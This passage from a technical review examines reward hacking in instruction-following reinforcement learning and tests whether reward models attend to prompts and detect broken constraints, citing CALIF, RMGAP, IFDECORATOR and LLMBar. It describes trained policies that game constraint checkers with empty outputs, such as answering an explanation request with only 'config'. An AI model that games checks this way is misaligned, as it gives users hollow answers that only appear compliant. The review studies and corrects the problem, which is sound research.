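where 7 is about the reward model's average score. If $V$ is 1 for a compliant response, a good one earns 2, an empty one earns 0.5 and a violation earns 0. This restored most of the loss on AlpacaEval but kept only about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. Part of the shortfall may come from a shorter run, since the researchers report this policy after 1,100 steps and their runs typically took about 2,000.

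### Constraint scores and answers to the request

IFBench's programs cannot measure whether a response answers the request. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, therefore scored response quality in addition to constraint satisfaction, which is the usual IFBench accuracy. For response quality, judge models rate from 1 to 10 how well the response answers the request, without seeing the constraint.

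They began with frontier models, averaging the ratings of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models that satisfied more constraints tended to write lower-quality responses. Weakness at the underlying tasks does not explain this, because the models they retested without the constraints all scored well. The models that satisfied the most constraints lost the most quality when the constraints were added. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, gave an explanation rated 9.33 when it received only the request. When also told to include exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check and was rated 2.00.

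Yoon and colleagues then compared public checkpoints of the Olmo 3 models from before and after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs, constraint satisfaction rose and response quality fell. However, this training also covered other tasks. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the mix for the reasoning models had about 105,000 prompts, of which 30,000 had constraints that programs could check and 21,000 were general chat scored by a judge model. In the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, IFBench accuracy rose from 28.3% to 41.6%, and the AlpacaEval score rose from 50.6% to 52.1%.

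Chat training thus seems to have protected ordinary answers but not answers to prompts with constraints. A likely reason is that the policy was never rewarded for both quality and adherence on the same prompt. On prompts with constraints, it earned 1 for satisfying them all and 0 otherwise, regardless of the answer's quality.

The public checkpoints differ in more than their training on constraints, so Yoon and colleagues also ran IF-RLVR themselves. They used five settings: Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, each with and without written reasoning, and the Tülu 3 policy. On average, constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98% to 44.93% and response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell in every setting, and it fell most on constraints about individual words, which had been the hardest for the policies to satisfy. One prompt asked the policy to explain a Python function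 without repeating any word more than five times, and the trained policy's entire response was "config".

### What the verifier leaves out

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to diagnose the problem. Here $x$ stands for the request alone and $c$ for the constraints, so the full prompt is the pair $(x,c)$. Under an ideal policy, the probability of a response $y$ to the full prompt is proportional to the product of two others: the probability that $y$ meets the constraints, $p(c \mid x,y)$, and the probability of $y$ given the request alone, $p(y \mid x)$. The factor of proportionality is the same for every response. The best response therefore maximizes

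$$\log p(c \mid x,y) + \log p(y \mid x).$$

The left term measures whether the response meets the constraints, and the verifier serves as a proxy for it. The verifier's reward omits the right term, which measures how plausible the response is as an answer to the request. The response "Config" scores as well on the left term as a real explanation that meets the limit, but far worse on the right term.

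The omitted term did collapse in training. For the smaller Qwen3 model without reasoning, the average log-likelihood per token given the request alone fell from −1.50 to −5.91, so the typical probability of a token fell from about 22% to 0.3%.

IF-RLVR sometimes takes likelihood into account. Yoon and colleagues included the usual penalty for drift, which favors responses that the original policy would have given to the full prompt. But they set its strength, $\beta$, to 0.001, which was too low to prevent the drop in quality. When they raised it to 0.05, quality returned to its original 3.98, but constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22% before training to 23.00%.

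### Rewarding likelihood within bounds

The obvious repair is to add the missing term to the reward. Its usual estimate is the average log-likelihood

$$\ell(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is again the original policy and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Yoon and colleagues tried a bonus that grew with $\ell(y)$, and the policy learned to repeat itself. Repeated phrases are easy to predict, so they raise the average likelihood without adding to the answer. Responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the share of two-token sequences that were unique fell from 71% to 18%.

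Their method, CALIF (calibrated likelihood for instruction following), rewards likelihood only within a range. Before training, the original policy writes one response to the full prompt and another to the request alone. The average log-likelihoods of these responses, both computed given the request alone, are the bounds $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$. With $r_{\text{ver}}$ for the fraction of constraints satisfied, the reward is

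$$r = \begin{cases} r_{\text{ver}} & \text{if } \ell(y) < \ell_0,\\ r_{\text{ver}} + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell(y) \le \ell_1 \text{ and } r_{\text{ver}} > 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Responses below the lower bound get no bonus because they are less plausible as answers than those the policy gave before training. Responses above the upper bound get no reward at all because they are more predictable than an unconstrained answer and may be repetitive. If sampling puts $\ell_0$ above $\ell_1$, there is no bonus, and only the upper bound applies.

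GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group, so a bonus of 0.1 can have a large effect even next to a reward of 1. If all eight responses to a prompt satisfy every constraint and half of them earn the bonus, the standardized rewards are +1 and −1, whatever the size of the bonus. This may be why bonuses from 0.001 to 1.0 all preserved quality.

Results for the smaller Qwen3 model without reasoning show what each bound contributes.

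| Reward | Constraint satisfaction (%) | Response quality | Average log-likelihood | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| IF-RLVR | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Unbounded likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

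Across the five settings, CALIF averaged 34.64% constraint satisfaction and a response quality of 4.59. It kept the original quality but gained less than half as much as IF-RLVR on constraints. Much of IF-RLVR's extra gain came from lower-quality responses. On prompts where the original policy failed the check and the trained one passed, quality fell by 2.05 points under IF-RLVR and by 0.28 under CALIF.

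CALIF's advantage extended to three benchmarks that grade responses against rubrics. Across five settings and nine measures, CALIF improved on the original policy in 40 of 45 comparisons, while IF-RLVR did so in only 14. IF-RLVR beat CALIF in four comparisons, all on the format measure, which most resembles the training constraints.

Asking a judge model for a score is a more direct way to reward quality. Yoon and colleagues gave the same bonus to responses that a 30-billion-parameter judge rated above its average. With this bonus, the Tülu 3 policy scored 5.43 on quality and 26.89% on constraint satisfaction, compared with 5.23 and 29.78% under CALIF. The judge used the same instructions as the evaluation, which gives the judge-based method an advantage on quality. CALIF needs no judge because it reuses the original policy, which the drift penalty already requires.

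But likelihood is an imperfect substitute for quality. A common misconception can be a very likely answer. Some constraints, such as IFBench's rule that each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet, make every compliant answer unlikely. If the original policy ignores such a rule and answers normally, its response sets a lower bound that may be too high for any compliant response to reach. In that case, CALIF gives no bonus and works like IF-RLVR.

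### What the judges count as quality

Yoon and colleagues scored response quality using instructions that Pyatkin and colleagues wrote for their own judge. Under these instructions, the judge bases its rating on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity. A judge that isn't shown a two-sentence limit may mark down a perfect two-sentence answer for lack of depth. Some IFBench constraints forbid an answer, such as "Only output this sentence here, ignore all other requests." A response that obeys this constraint should get full marks for adherence but almost none for quality. Pyatkin and colleagues checked their prompts by hand to avoid conflicts between request and constraint, but this template remained in the benchmark. Part of the trade-off among frontier models therefore comes from how Yoon and colleagues measured it.

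IF-RLVR lowered response quality by an average of 1.26 points even on prompts where the policy passed the check both before and after training. The constraint cannot explain the drop, because the original policy had met it with a better answer. For example, before training, the policy that wrote "config" had explained the function within the same word limit and received a 7. Under CALIF, quality on such prompts hardly changed.

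The judge's tendency to score in-depth responses higher may still exaggerate the harm, since IF-RLVR made responses much shorter. The rubric benchmarks also use judge models, but to check specific requirements. IF-RLVR hurt the smaller Qwen3 model without reasoning on these benchmarks too. The share of its responses that met every criterion on AdvancedIF's single-turn prompts fell from 18.1% to 12.4%.

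Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, found a trade-off between adherence and quality when they measured quality by correct answers instead of judgments. They took problems that a model had solved, extracted constraints from its solutions, such as the length or some of the keywords, and gave the model the same problems with these constraints added. The constraints could not make a problem unsolvable, because the model's original solution already met them. On mathematics problems with up to 16 required keywords, eight models satisfied over 94% of the constraints on average but solved only 84% of the problems.

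Only part of that loss comes from the constraints. In a control with six models, Qi and colleagues reworded the mathematics problems to match the length of the constrained prompts. The models still solved 93% to 98% of them, compared with 87% to 91% when the prompts carried five constraints. The constraints themselves therefore lowered the solve rate by 3 to 8 percentage points. Trying to meet a constraint can evidently make an answer worse even without recent training on constraint checks, though the drop is much smaller than in the IF-RLVR experiments.

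### Measuring separately, training on both

The response "Config" is poor, but it also fails to follow the prompt, which asked for an explanation. IF-RLVR's failures therefore show that checking constraints measures only part of adherence. Evidence that adherence itself is a bad target would require a policy that still writes poor answers when it is rewarded both for meeting the constraints and for doing the requested task.

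*IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment close to that test. Its reward is 1 only if a response satisfies every constraint and a judge model decides that it fulfills the intent of the instruction. The intent check is a yes-or-no question, so extra depth or polish doesn't raise the reward. With this reward, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy's IFEval accuracy rose from 72.6% to 83.7%, while its average on 12 benchmarks of general ability barely changed, from 67.0% to 67.2%.

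Guo and colleagues also wrote trap prompts to catch empty compliance. One asks for a blog title in double angle brackets and gives the bracketed word "title" as an example, which a policy can copy. When only programs checked the responses, the policy took such shortcuts on up to 66% of trap prompts, and a drift penalty did not solve the problem. They report that the intent check cut the rate from 14.5% to 7.6%. This suggests that a reward for the whole prompt can prevent much of the empty compliance without a reward for general quality. A rubric that includes the request as an item, or FLIP's test of whether the request can be inferred from the response, could serve the same purpose.

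Guo and colleagues kept the trap prompts out of the reward because a policy can learn to exploit any measure it trains on. Yoon and colleagues detected the problem only by scoring constraints and answers separately. With a single overall score, an empty response that meets the constraint and a good one that breaks it could get the same middling mark. The evidence therefore supports measuring adherence and quality separately, and counts only against training on one of them alone.

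Training on both adherence and quality raises the question of how much of one to give up for the other. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) avoid setting this trade-off in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*. Their method, POLPO, ranks one response above another only if it passes every check the other passes and at least one more. If a prompt asked for a two-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue, a response that gave one would rank above both a two-sentence evasion and a five-paragraph explanation, but neither of those would rank above the other.

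In one experiment, a policy assembled small programs that had to pass 60 tests. When the reward was the fraction of tests passed, the average pass rate reached 98%, but the policy had only a 0.03% chance of passing one of the tests. At the same point in training, POLPO had a 99% chance of passing that test. For open-ended requests, one of the checks would have to be whether the response answers the request, which usually requires a judge model.

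Defenders of a single reward can reply that human preferences already balance adherence against quality, so developers do not have to choose a rule for combining the two. But ordinary preference rewards can give adherence too little weight. In the checklist experiments, training on Skywork's preferences improved a policy's answers to general requests but made it slightly worse at following IFEval's constraints.

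## Do reward models change their ranking when the prompt changes?

If reward models ignore the prompt, their rankings should stay the same when the prompt changes. Researchers have tested this in four ways, some much stronger than others. Removing the prompt is the weakest test, because a response often reveals which question it answers. Substituting a random prompt makes every response irrelevant, so there is no right ranking to compare with. A closely related prompt is harder to tell from the original, but the right ranking is still usually unknown. The strongest test changes the prompt so that a different response becomes the right one. A model that ignores the prompt must then make mistakes, and their number can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

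### Removing the question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested four reward models for mathematics that were trained on solutions labeled correct or incorrect, not on preferences. For each problem, the researchers sampled several solutions from a language model and kept the one with the highest reward. They repeated the selection with the question removed from the reward model's input, and again with solutions paired with the wrong questions. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks, in percent.

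| Policy and reward model | One solution, no selection | Full input | Question removed | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Qwen 7B, Skywork 7B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 1B, Llama 8B trained on final answers, best of 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 1B, Llama 8B trained on steps, best of 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

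Selection by reward models kept between 71% and 93% of its benefit when the question was removed. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent and that the question matters little.

A reward model that normally reads the question can still do well without it, because a worked solution usually repeats the numbers in the problem and names the quantity to be found. If a solution claims that five crates of 12 bottles hold 62 bottles, the error is visible without the question. The Llama model trained on final answers also did equally well without the question and without the first half of each solution (32.2% in both cases), so it is hard to argue that the question matters less to it than the reasoning does.

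Pairing the solutions with the wrong question had a much larger effect. It removed the whole benefit of selection for both Llama models and nearly all of it for the larger Skywork model. A sound model should behave this way, because every solution is wrong for a different problem and none is better than another. The paper doesn't specify whether all the solutions to a problem were paired with the same wrong question. If they weren't, the prompt-only offset would vary among them and add noise to the ranking.

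The researchers also replaced the numbers in the questions with random ones. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, this changed the smaller Skywork model's rewards more than substituting a different question did. The model's rewards therefore depend at least partly on the question.

### Substituting another prompt

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested a wider set of prompt substitutions on six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Three were trained on comparisons and three on ratings of named attributes. The researchers took responses from the HelpSteer2 validation set, replaced the prompts without changing the responses, and measured how far each score fell, in standard deviations of the original scores. They also counted how often a response scored higher under its own prompt than under every substitute. Random guessing would give 20% with four substitutes and 25% with three.

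| Substitute prompt | Fall in score, range over six models | Own prompt scores highest |
|---|---|---|
| Four random prompts | 1.09 to 3.65 | 88% to 99% |
| The four prompts closest in wording | 1.19 to 3.38 | 90% to 98% |
| Three related tasks | 1.08 to 2.55 | 94% to 97% |
| A broader question that includes the original | 0.67 to 1.19 | 90% to 95% |
| One part of the original question | 0.70 to 1.29 | 69% to 79% |

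Rewording the original prompt moved scores by only 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations on average, so scores change far more with the task than with the wording. The models did worst when the substitute prompt was one part of the original question, but some of those results may be correct, because a response that covers only half of a question suits the narrower question better.

These comparisons hold the response fixed and change the prompt, so the prompt-only offset does not cancel, and some prompts might score higher whatever the response. To test this, the researchers replaced every response with the same polite sentence. The original prompt then beat four random ones about 20% of the time, as expected by chance, so the offset cannot explain the results with random prompts. Against related tasks, however, the original prompt won 43% and 47% of the time for two models, so part of the penalty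 these models give a related task does not depend on the response.

The size of the penalty also depends on formatting. When the researchers left out the marker that ends a response, the penalty for a random prompt fell from 3.16 to 0.51 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the newest of the comparison-trained models. A formatting mistake could therefore make a reward model appear almost insensitive to the prompt.

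### Falling scores and changing rankings

A wrong prompt may lower every response's score equally, so a large penalty does not prove that the ranking changes. Testing for a change in ranking requires checking whether better responses still score higher than worse ones under the new prompt.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used 378 prompts from the original HelpSteer dataset, each with four rated responses. Among responses to the same prompt, they estimated how many standard deviations the reward model's score rises when the human helpfulness rating rises by one point. In one condition, they replaced every prompt with "Please respond."

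| Reward model | Own prompt | Fixed instruction | Random wrong prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.39 | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 | −0.13 | −0.22 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| ArmoRM, helpfulness head | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0.41 | −0.19 | −0.17 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

If these models mostly ignored the prompt when judging responses, the figures would barely change across a row. For three models, the relationship between human ratings and reward scores reversed under a wrong prompt, so responses that people had rated higher scored lower. This is probably because a good response is more specific to its own prompt and looks more out of place under another. For the other three models, the relationship was still a third to a half as strong, which roughly measures how far each relies on qualities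 that don't depend on the prompt. On HelpSteer2, the relationship weakened for all six models but stayed slightly positive.

By contrast, QRM-Llama3-8B kept most of its reward gap when Mao and colleagues replaced the prompts with random ones. They used pairs from the model's own training data, which it may have partly memorized, and reward models evidently differ.

Comparison training seems to make a model somewhat less sensitive to the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small Qwen3 models on the same HelpSteer2 pairs with either the Bradley–Terry loss or a loss that predicts each response's rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the average penalty for a random prompt was 2.00 after comparison training and 2.75 after training on ratings; at 0.6 billion, it was 1.88 and 2.51. At each size, all five comparison-trained models had smaller penalties than every model trained on ratings.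 This supports the direction of Mao and colleagues' argument but not a strong form of it, because the larger comparison-trained models still scored a response highest under its own prompt 95% of the time.

### Why scores cluster by a prompt the model cannot see

When "Please respond." replaces every prompt, the six models' scores still cluster by the original prompt, which looks like evidence that the models neglect the prompt. On HelpSteer with the original prompts, 45% to 65% of the variation in the models' scores lies between prompts, and the rest lies among responses to the same prompt. For human ratings, the share between prompts is only 26%. With the fixed instruction, the models' share is still 47% to 79%.

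The clustering shows only that responses to the same prompt resemble one another in ways that affect the reward. For example, four answers to a programming question all contain code, and four answers about the sky are all short passages of physics. A reward model that gives code a low score as a reply to "Please respond." will give all four programming answers low scores.

Replacing the original prompts with a fixed instruction changes which prompts' responses score highly. With the original prompts, the average score for a prompt's responses had a correlation of 0.40 to 0.58 with their average human rating. Under the fixed instruction, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. For five of the six models, a prompt's average score under the fixed instruction had a correlation of at most 0.20 with its average under the original prompt. So the models needed the original prompts as input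 for their scores to show which ones had received good answers. The original correlations are somewhat inflated, because both averages cover the same four responses. When the researchers took the two averages from different halves of the responses, the correlation was 0.22 to 0.31. The correlation between human ratings of the two halves was only 0.38, so the models came fairly close to what the data allows.

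Differences in a reward model's average score between prompts matter when a developer pools responses to many prompts and keeps the best for training. In the main experiment, the researchers pooled all 1,512 HelpSteer responses and kept the 30% with the highest scores. The selected responses had an average helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible selection. The researchers then subtracted from each score the average score of 12 separately generated responses to the same prompt. This doesn't change the ranking of responses within a prompt, but it lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points. On IFEval prompts, it lowered the share of selected responses that met every constraint by 6 to 11 percentage points.

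The comparison loss does not determine the prompt-only offset, but in practice the offset that trained models learn is useful. Training a model to predict each prompt's average rating as well can improve it further. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way selected responses rated 0.12 points higher than a model trained without that target, but was slightly less accurate at ranking responses to the same prompt (75.3% against 76.1%). A benchmark of such rankings would therefore have favored the model that selected lower-rated responses.

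### Prompts that make each response right in turn

None of these substitutions has a known correct ranking. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark that does. Its 1,097 instances cover chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Each contains four responses to the same task in different styles, which vary in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, with five levels for each. Any two styles in an instance must differ by at least eight levels in total across these five dimensions.

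A language model then read all four responses and wrote a new prompt for each one, describing a situation in which only that response would fit well. It was told not to name the style directly. Each prompt was also reworded twice, for a total of 12 prompts per instance. In one instance, all four responses explain armed robbery. A two-sentence formal definition suits someone preparing legal documents, while a long, casual explanation suits a safety workshop for teenagers.

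A reward model that ignores the prompt, however well it judges writing quality, gives the four responses fixed scores $s_1, \dots, s_4$. It always picks the same response, which is correct for a quarter of the prompts, so its accuracy at picking the best of four is exactly 25%. For any two responses $i$ and $j$, ranking them correctly requires $s_i > s_j$ under the prompt written for $i$ and $s_j > s_i$ under the prompt written for $j$. Exactly one of these holds unless the scores tie, so pairwise accuracy is 50%.

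Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models and measured how often each one ranked all four responses in the same order under three wordings of a prompt. A model that ignores the prompt would keep the same order every time, while random scores would produce the same order once in 576 cases. The table shows both baselines and some of the results, in percent.

| Reward model | Pairs | Best of four | Same order under three wordings |
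|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the prompt | 50 | 25 | 100 |
| Random scores | 50 | 25 | 0.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scalar | 69.97 | 49.16 | 57.95 |
| Qwen3-235B, ranks all four | 69.77 | 49.27 | 16.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranks all four | 67.83 | 46.75 | 10.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, probability of "yes" | 66.81 | 43.82 | 34.58 |
| Qwen3-235B, scores from 1 to 10 | 58.08 | 34.61 | 40.01 |

The best models are well above the baselines and far from perfect. The pairwise figure also limits how often a ranking reverses when it should. Let $f$ be the share of pairs that a model orders correctly under both prompts, which requires a reversal, and $w$ the share it orders wrongly under both. It gets one of the two prompts right for all the other pairs, so its accuracy is

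$$A = f + \tfrac12(1 - f - w), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad f - w = 2A - 1.$$

With $A$ at 0.70, $f - w$ is 0.40. The best scalar model therefore reversed its ranking correctly for between 40% and 70% of pairs. For the other 30% to 60%, it either kept the same order under both prompts or reversed it in the wrong direction.

In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiments, the same Skywork model scored responses higher under their own prompt than under three related tasks 97% of the time. On RMGAP, it picked the right response out of four only 49% of the time. The model is evidently much better at identifying whether a response addresses the request than at selecting which of four relevant responses suits the situation.

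Zhou and Li don't break their results down by style, so it is unclear whether the model fails to detect what the prompt calls for, or detects it but has too strong a general preference for long, organized responses.

### Scalar and generative models

Specialized scalar models were about as accurate as general language models many times their size, and their rankings were much more consistent when the prompt's wording changed. Part of that advantage in consistency comes from how the generative models had to answer. A model that ranks four responses at once must choose among 24 orders, and a single swap near the bottom counts as inconsistent. The researchers also shuffled the responses before each ranking, so some of the inconsistency may come from the order of the responses rather than the wording of the prompt.

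Tied scores explain the weakest results. A model that gives whole numbers from 1 to 10 often gives two responses the same score, and the benchmark counts a tie as an error. Qwen2.5-7B scored 43.8% on pairs with this method, lower than a model that ignores the prompt would score. When the same responses were scored by the model's probability of answering "yes" to whether a response is good, accuracy was 66.8%, so the model could detect differences that the ten-point scale was too coarse to express.

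The judging instructions were also a handicap because they covered whether a response addresses the query "directly and comprehensively" and is accurate and useful, but did not mention tone, audience or level of detail. A judge that took "comprehensively" literally would favor the longer explanation of armed robbery even when the prompt called for a short definition. A judge told to consider the reader's situation might do better, as RewardAnything's results with explicit principles suggest.

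### How far to trust the synthetic prompts

Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, so some of the reward models' apparent errors may be faults in the benchmark. Two language models rated every instance on how clear its prompts were, how strongly each prompt favored its intended response, and how well it matched that response's content. A third model settled disagreements. The average over an instance's four prompts had to reach 7 out of 10 on each measure, so one weak prompt could pass alongside three good ones. People inspected a random 20% of the instances.

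The reviewers knew which response each prompt was supposed to favor, which makes agreement easier. When DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the reviewers, later had to rank the responses without that information, it put the intended one first less than half the time. Zhou and Li do not report how accurately people do the same task, so it is unclear whether a perfect score is possible.

The right answer can be debatable, as in the armed robbery example. The prompt about legal documents asks for a precise and objective definition, and the intended response is the two-sentence one. But a lawyer could reasonably prefer another formal response in the set, which lists the elements of the crime: a weapon or threat, intent, and the taking of property. Errors in the labels would make reward models look less sensitive to the prompt than they are, so the measured accuracy is probably somewhat too low for the best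 models.

RMGAP mostly tests sensitivity to styles that a prompt implies by describing a situation, whereas many real prompts state a constraint outright. Stated constraints are not necessarily easier, since ordinary reward models did no better than guessing on the word limits that Cai and colleagues tested.

### Sensitivity to the wrong things

A ranking can also change when it should not, so a change is not good in itself. On RMGAP, the best scalar model reordered the four responses in 42% of cases when only the wording of the prompt changed, though many of these changes may be swaps between responses with nearly equal scores.

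Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, found a more troubling case in the same model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. They built pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they describe a person as black or white, or as female or male. For this test, they used pairs where the difference should not affect the answer, such as requests for cooking instructions. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt, kept those with no demographic words to swap, and scored each one with both versions of the prompt.

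The same response scored 0.24 higher on average under the white or male version. The difference also depended on which version had produced the response:

| Comparison | Responses written for the white or male prompt | Responses written for the black or female prompt | Constant shift | Own-prompt bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White minus black | 0.331 | 0.153 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Male minus female | 0.379 | 0.088 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

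The constant shift is the average of the two columns before it, and the bonus is half their difference. The shift depends only on the prompt, so it cannot affect best-of-n or GRPO, but it would tend to make pooled selection keep more responses to the white and male prompts.

The own-prompt bonus affects rankings. Changing the description from one group to the other moves the reward gap between two responses by twice the bonus, or about 0.18 for race and 0.29 for gender. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this would turn an even comparison into a 54% preference for race and a 57% preference for gender. The effect is small for one pair, but it can accumulate over many reinforcement learning updates. When Demir and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with ordinary GRPO, its reward rose while its responses, as rated by judge models, increasingly differed by group in advice, tone and assumed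 ability.

The most successful remedy tested swaps any demographic words, scores the responses to both versions under the same prompt so that the constant shift cancels, and penalizes a difference between the two average scores. This reduced the differences but did not return the policy to its starting point.

Developers normally want an own-prompt bonus, since a response written for a prompt should fit it better than one written for another. The bonus is a fault only when the prompts differ in ways that are irrelevant to the task. A swap test can distinguish these cases only if someone has decided beforehand which differences should count.

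### How far the charge of neglect holds

Most of the reward models in these experiments take the prompt into account. Their scores fall sharply under the wrong prompt, their agreement with human rankings mostly disappears, and the better models often reverse a preference when the prompt calls for it. But they may still give the prompt too little weight. Models trained on comparisons are less sensitive to it than models trained on ratings, and even the best models respond more reliably to the prompt's topic than to its instructions about how to write the answer.

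A general increase in prompt sensitivity is therefore a poor goal for training. The Skywork model already reacts to a person's race in a request for cooking instructions, yet it fails to reverse at least 30% of RMGAP pairs correctly. A remedy for neglect should raise the share of correct reversals without making rankings depend more on wording or irrelevant details about the user.

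## Do reward models notice a broken instruction when quality is equal or opposed?

A reward model that responds to the prompt can still prefer a response that breaks an instruction. It may fail to detect the violation, or it may detect it and give it too little weight. A crossed test can tell these faults apart. It uses one prompt with a constraint and four responses, so that a compliant and a violating response each come in a plain and a polished version. For "In two sentences, explain why the sky is blue", the polished compliant answer might be two vivid sentences, and the plain violating answer five dull paragraphs. Suppose a reward model gives these scores:

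| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Violating | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Meeting the constraint adds 0.5 to the score, and polish adds 2.0. When both responses are equally polished, the compliant one scores 0.5 higher, so the reward model ranks them correctly. But a polished response that violates the constraint scores 1.5 higher than a plain one that meets it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted probability that people will choose the violation is then $\sigma(1.5) \approx 0.82$.

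### How overall accuracy hides the fault

Suppose a benchmark has 100 pairs of responses. The compliant response is more polished in 70 pairs, and the violating response is more polished in 10. In the other 20, the two are equally polished (both plain in 10 pairs and both polished in 10). The reward model above gets 90% of the pairs right, but it fails on all 10 pairs in which the violating response is more polished.

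The table compares it with two other imaginary models that score polished responses higher. One does not detect the violation, and the other detects it only in plain responses, as might happen if a judge were lenient toward good writing. Ties count as half right.

| | Gives the violation too little weight | Never detects the violation | Misses it in polished responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant lead, both plain | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
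| Compliant lead, both polished | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Compliant lead, violation more polished | −1.5 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Accuracy on the 100 pairs | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| Accuracy after subtracting 2.0 for polish | 100% | 50% | 90% |

All three models score respectably on the benchmark, and all three fail when the more polished response is the one that breaks the instruction. Only the pairs with equal polish distinguish them. Subtracting the polish bonus fully repairs the model that underweights violations, but it reduces the model that never detects them to chance accuracy, because that model measured only polish.

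RM-Bench crosses style with correctness in a similar way. The main benchmarks for adherence each cover only part of the crossed design.

### LLMBar sets appeal against adherence

Zeng and colleagues designed 319 of LLMBar's 419 pairs to be misleading. For the largest group, they took an instruction and searched for a similar one that asked for something different. The preferred response was usually a weak language model's answer to the original instruction, and the rejected response was a better-written answer to the similar one. They discarded candidate pairs that ChatGPT mostly judged correctly, then checked the rest by hand.

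Two reward models from 2023 scored 31% and 38% on these pairs, where guessing gives 50%. They scored about 70% on LLMBar's other 100 pairs, which came from existing preference data. GPT-4 judges scored between 73% and 83% on the misleading pairs, depending on the prompt, and human experts agreed with each other 95% of the time.

A score well below 50% suggests that the reward models favored the polished response, although the filtering against ChatGPT also selected pairs likely to mislead other models. The score does not show whether the reward models detected the broken instruction, since all three imaginary models would fail such pairs.

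Adding general rules to GPT-4's judging prompt, including one to put honest execution of the instruction first, raised its accuracy from 73% to 81%. The rules don't identify any particular violation, so many of its errors probably came from giving adherence too little weight or not looking for violations unless told to. Asking it to reason in writing before judging, with the same rules, gave only 77%, and the researchers found that the written reasoning often favored the superficially better response.

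### Precise constraints in RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2's subset on precise constraints comes closer to holding quality equal. Malik and colleagues took 160 prompts from real users and added a constraint to each, such as "Answer without the letter u". Programs identified one response that met the constraint and three that broke it. The researchers checked by hand that meeting the constraint had not made the compliant response worse in other ways.

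The table gives accuracy in percent on this subset and on Focus, which tests whether a response stays on the request. Guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Type | Precise constraints | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 66.3 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | judge | 61.9 | 80.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | judge | 54.4 | 92.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | scalar | 50.0 | 96.4 |
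| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | scalar | 41.9 | 90.3 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | scalar | 37.2 | 95.4 |

Reward models that almost always detect an off-topic answer often fail to detect a broken constraint. The benchmark's overall score can hide this because precise constraints are only one of six subsets. The Skywork model built on Qwen3 averages 78.4%, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found the same imbalance in their own tests of it, with 49% on precise constraints and 94% on safety.

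A score of 50% is stronger when choosing among four responses than when choosing between two. If the Bradley–Terry model also applied to four-way choices, a compliant response that won half the time against three violations would beat any one of them 75% of the time. A score of 66% would correspond to about 86% on pairs.

More recent judges do better. In *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), Gemini-3-Flash scored 79.4% on this subset. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) introduces ReVeR, a judge built on a 4-billion-parameter model that can use tools and scores each response separately against a rubric. ReVeR reached 55.0%, compared with 41.9% for the next-best model in its comparison. The Skywork model at the top of the table still scores higher than ReVeR. On RewardBench's Chat category, where constraints matter less, ReVeR scored 85.4% and the best reasoning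 model 95.3%.
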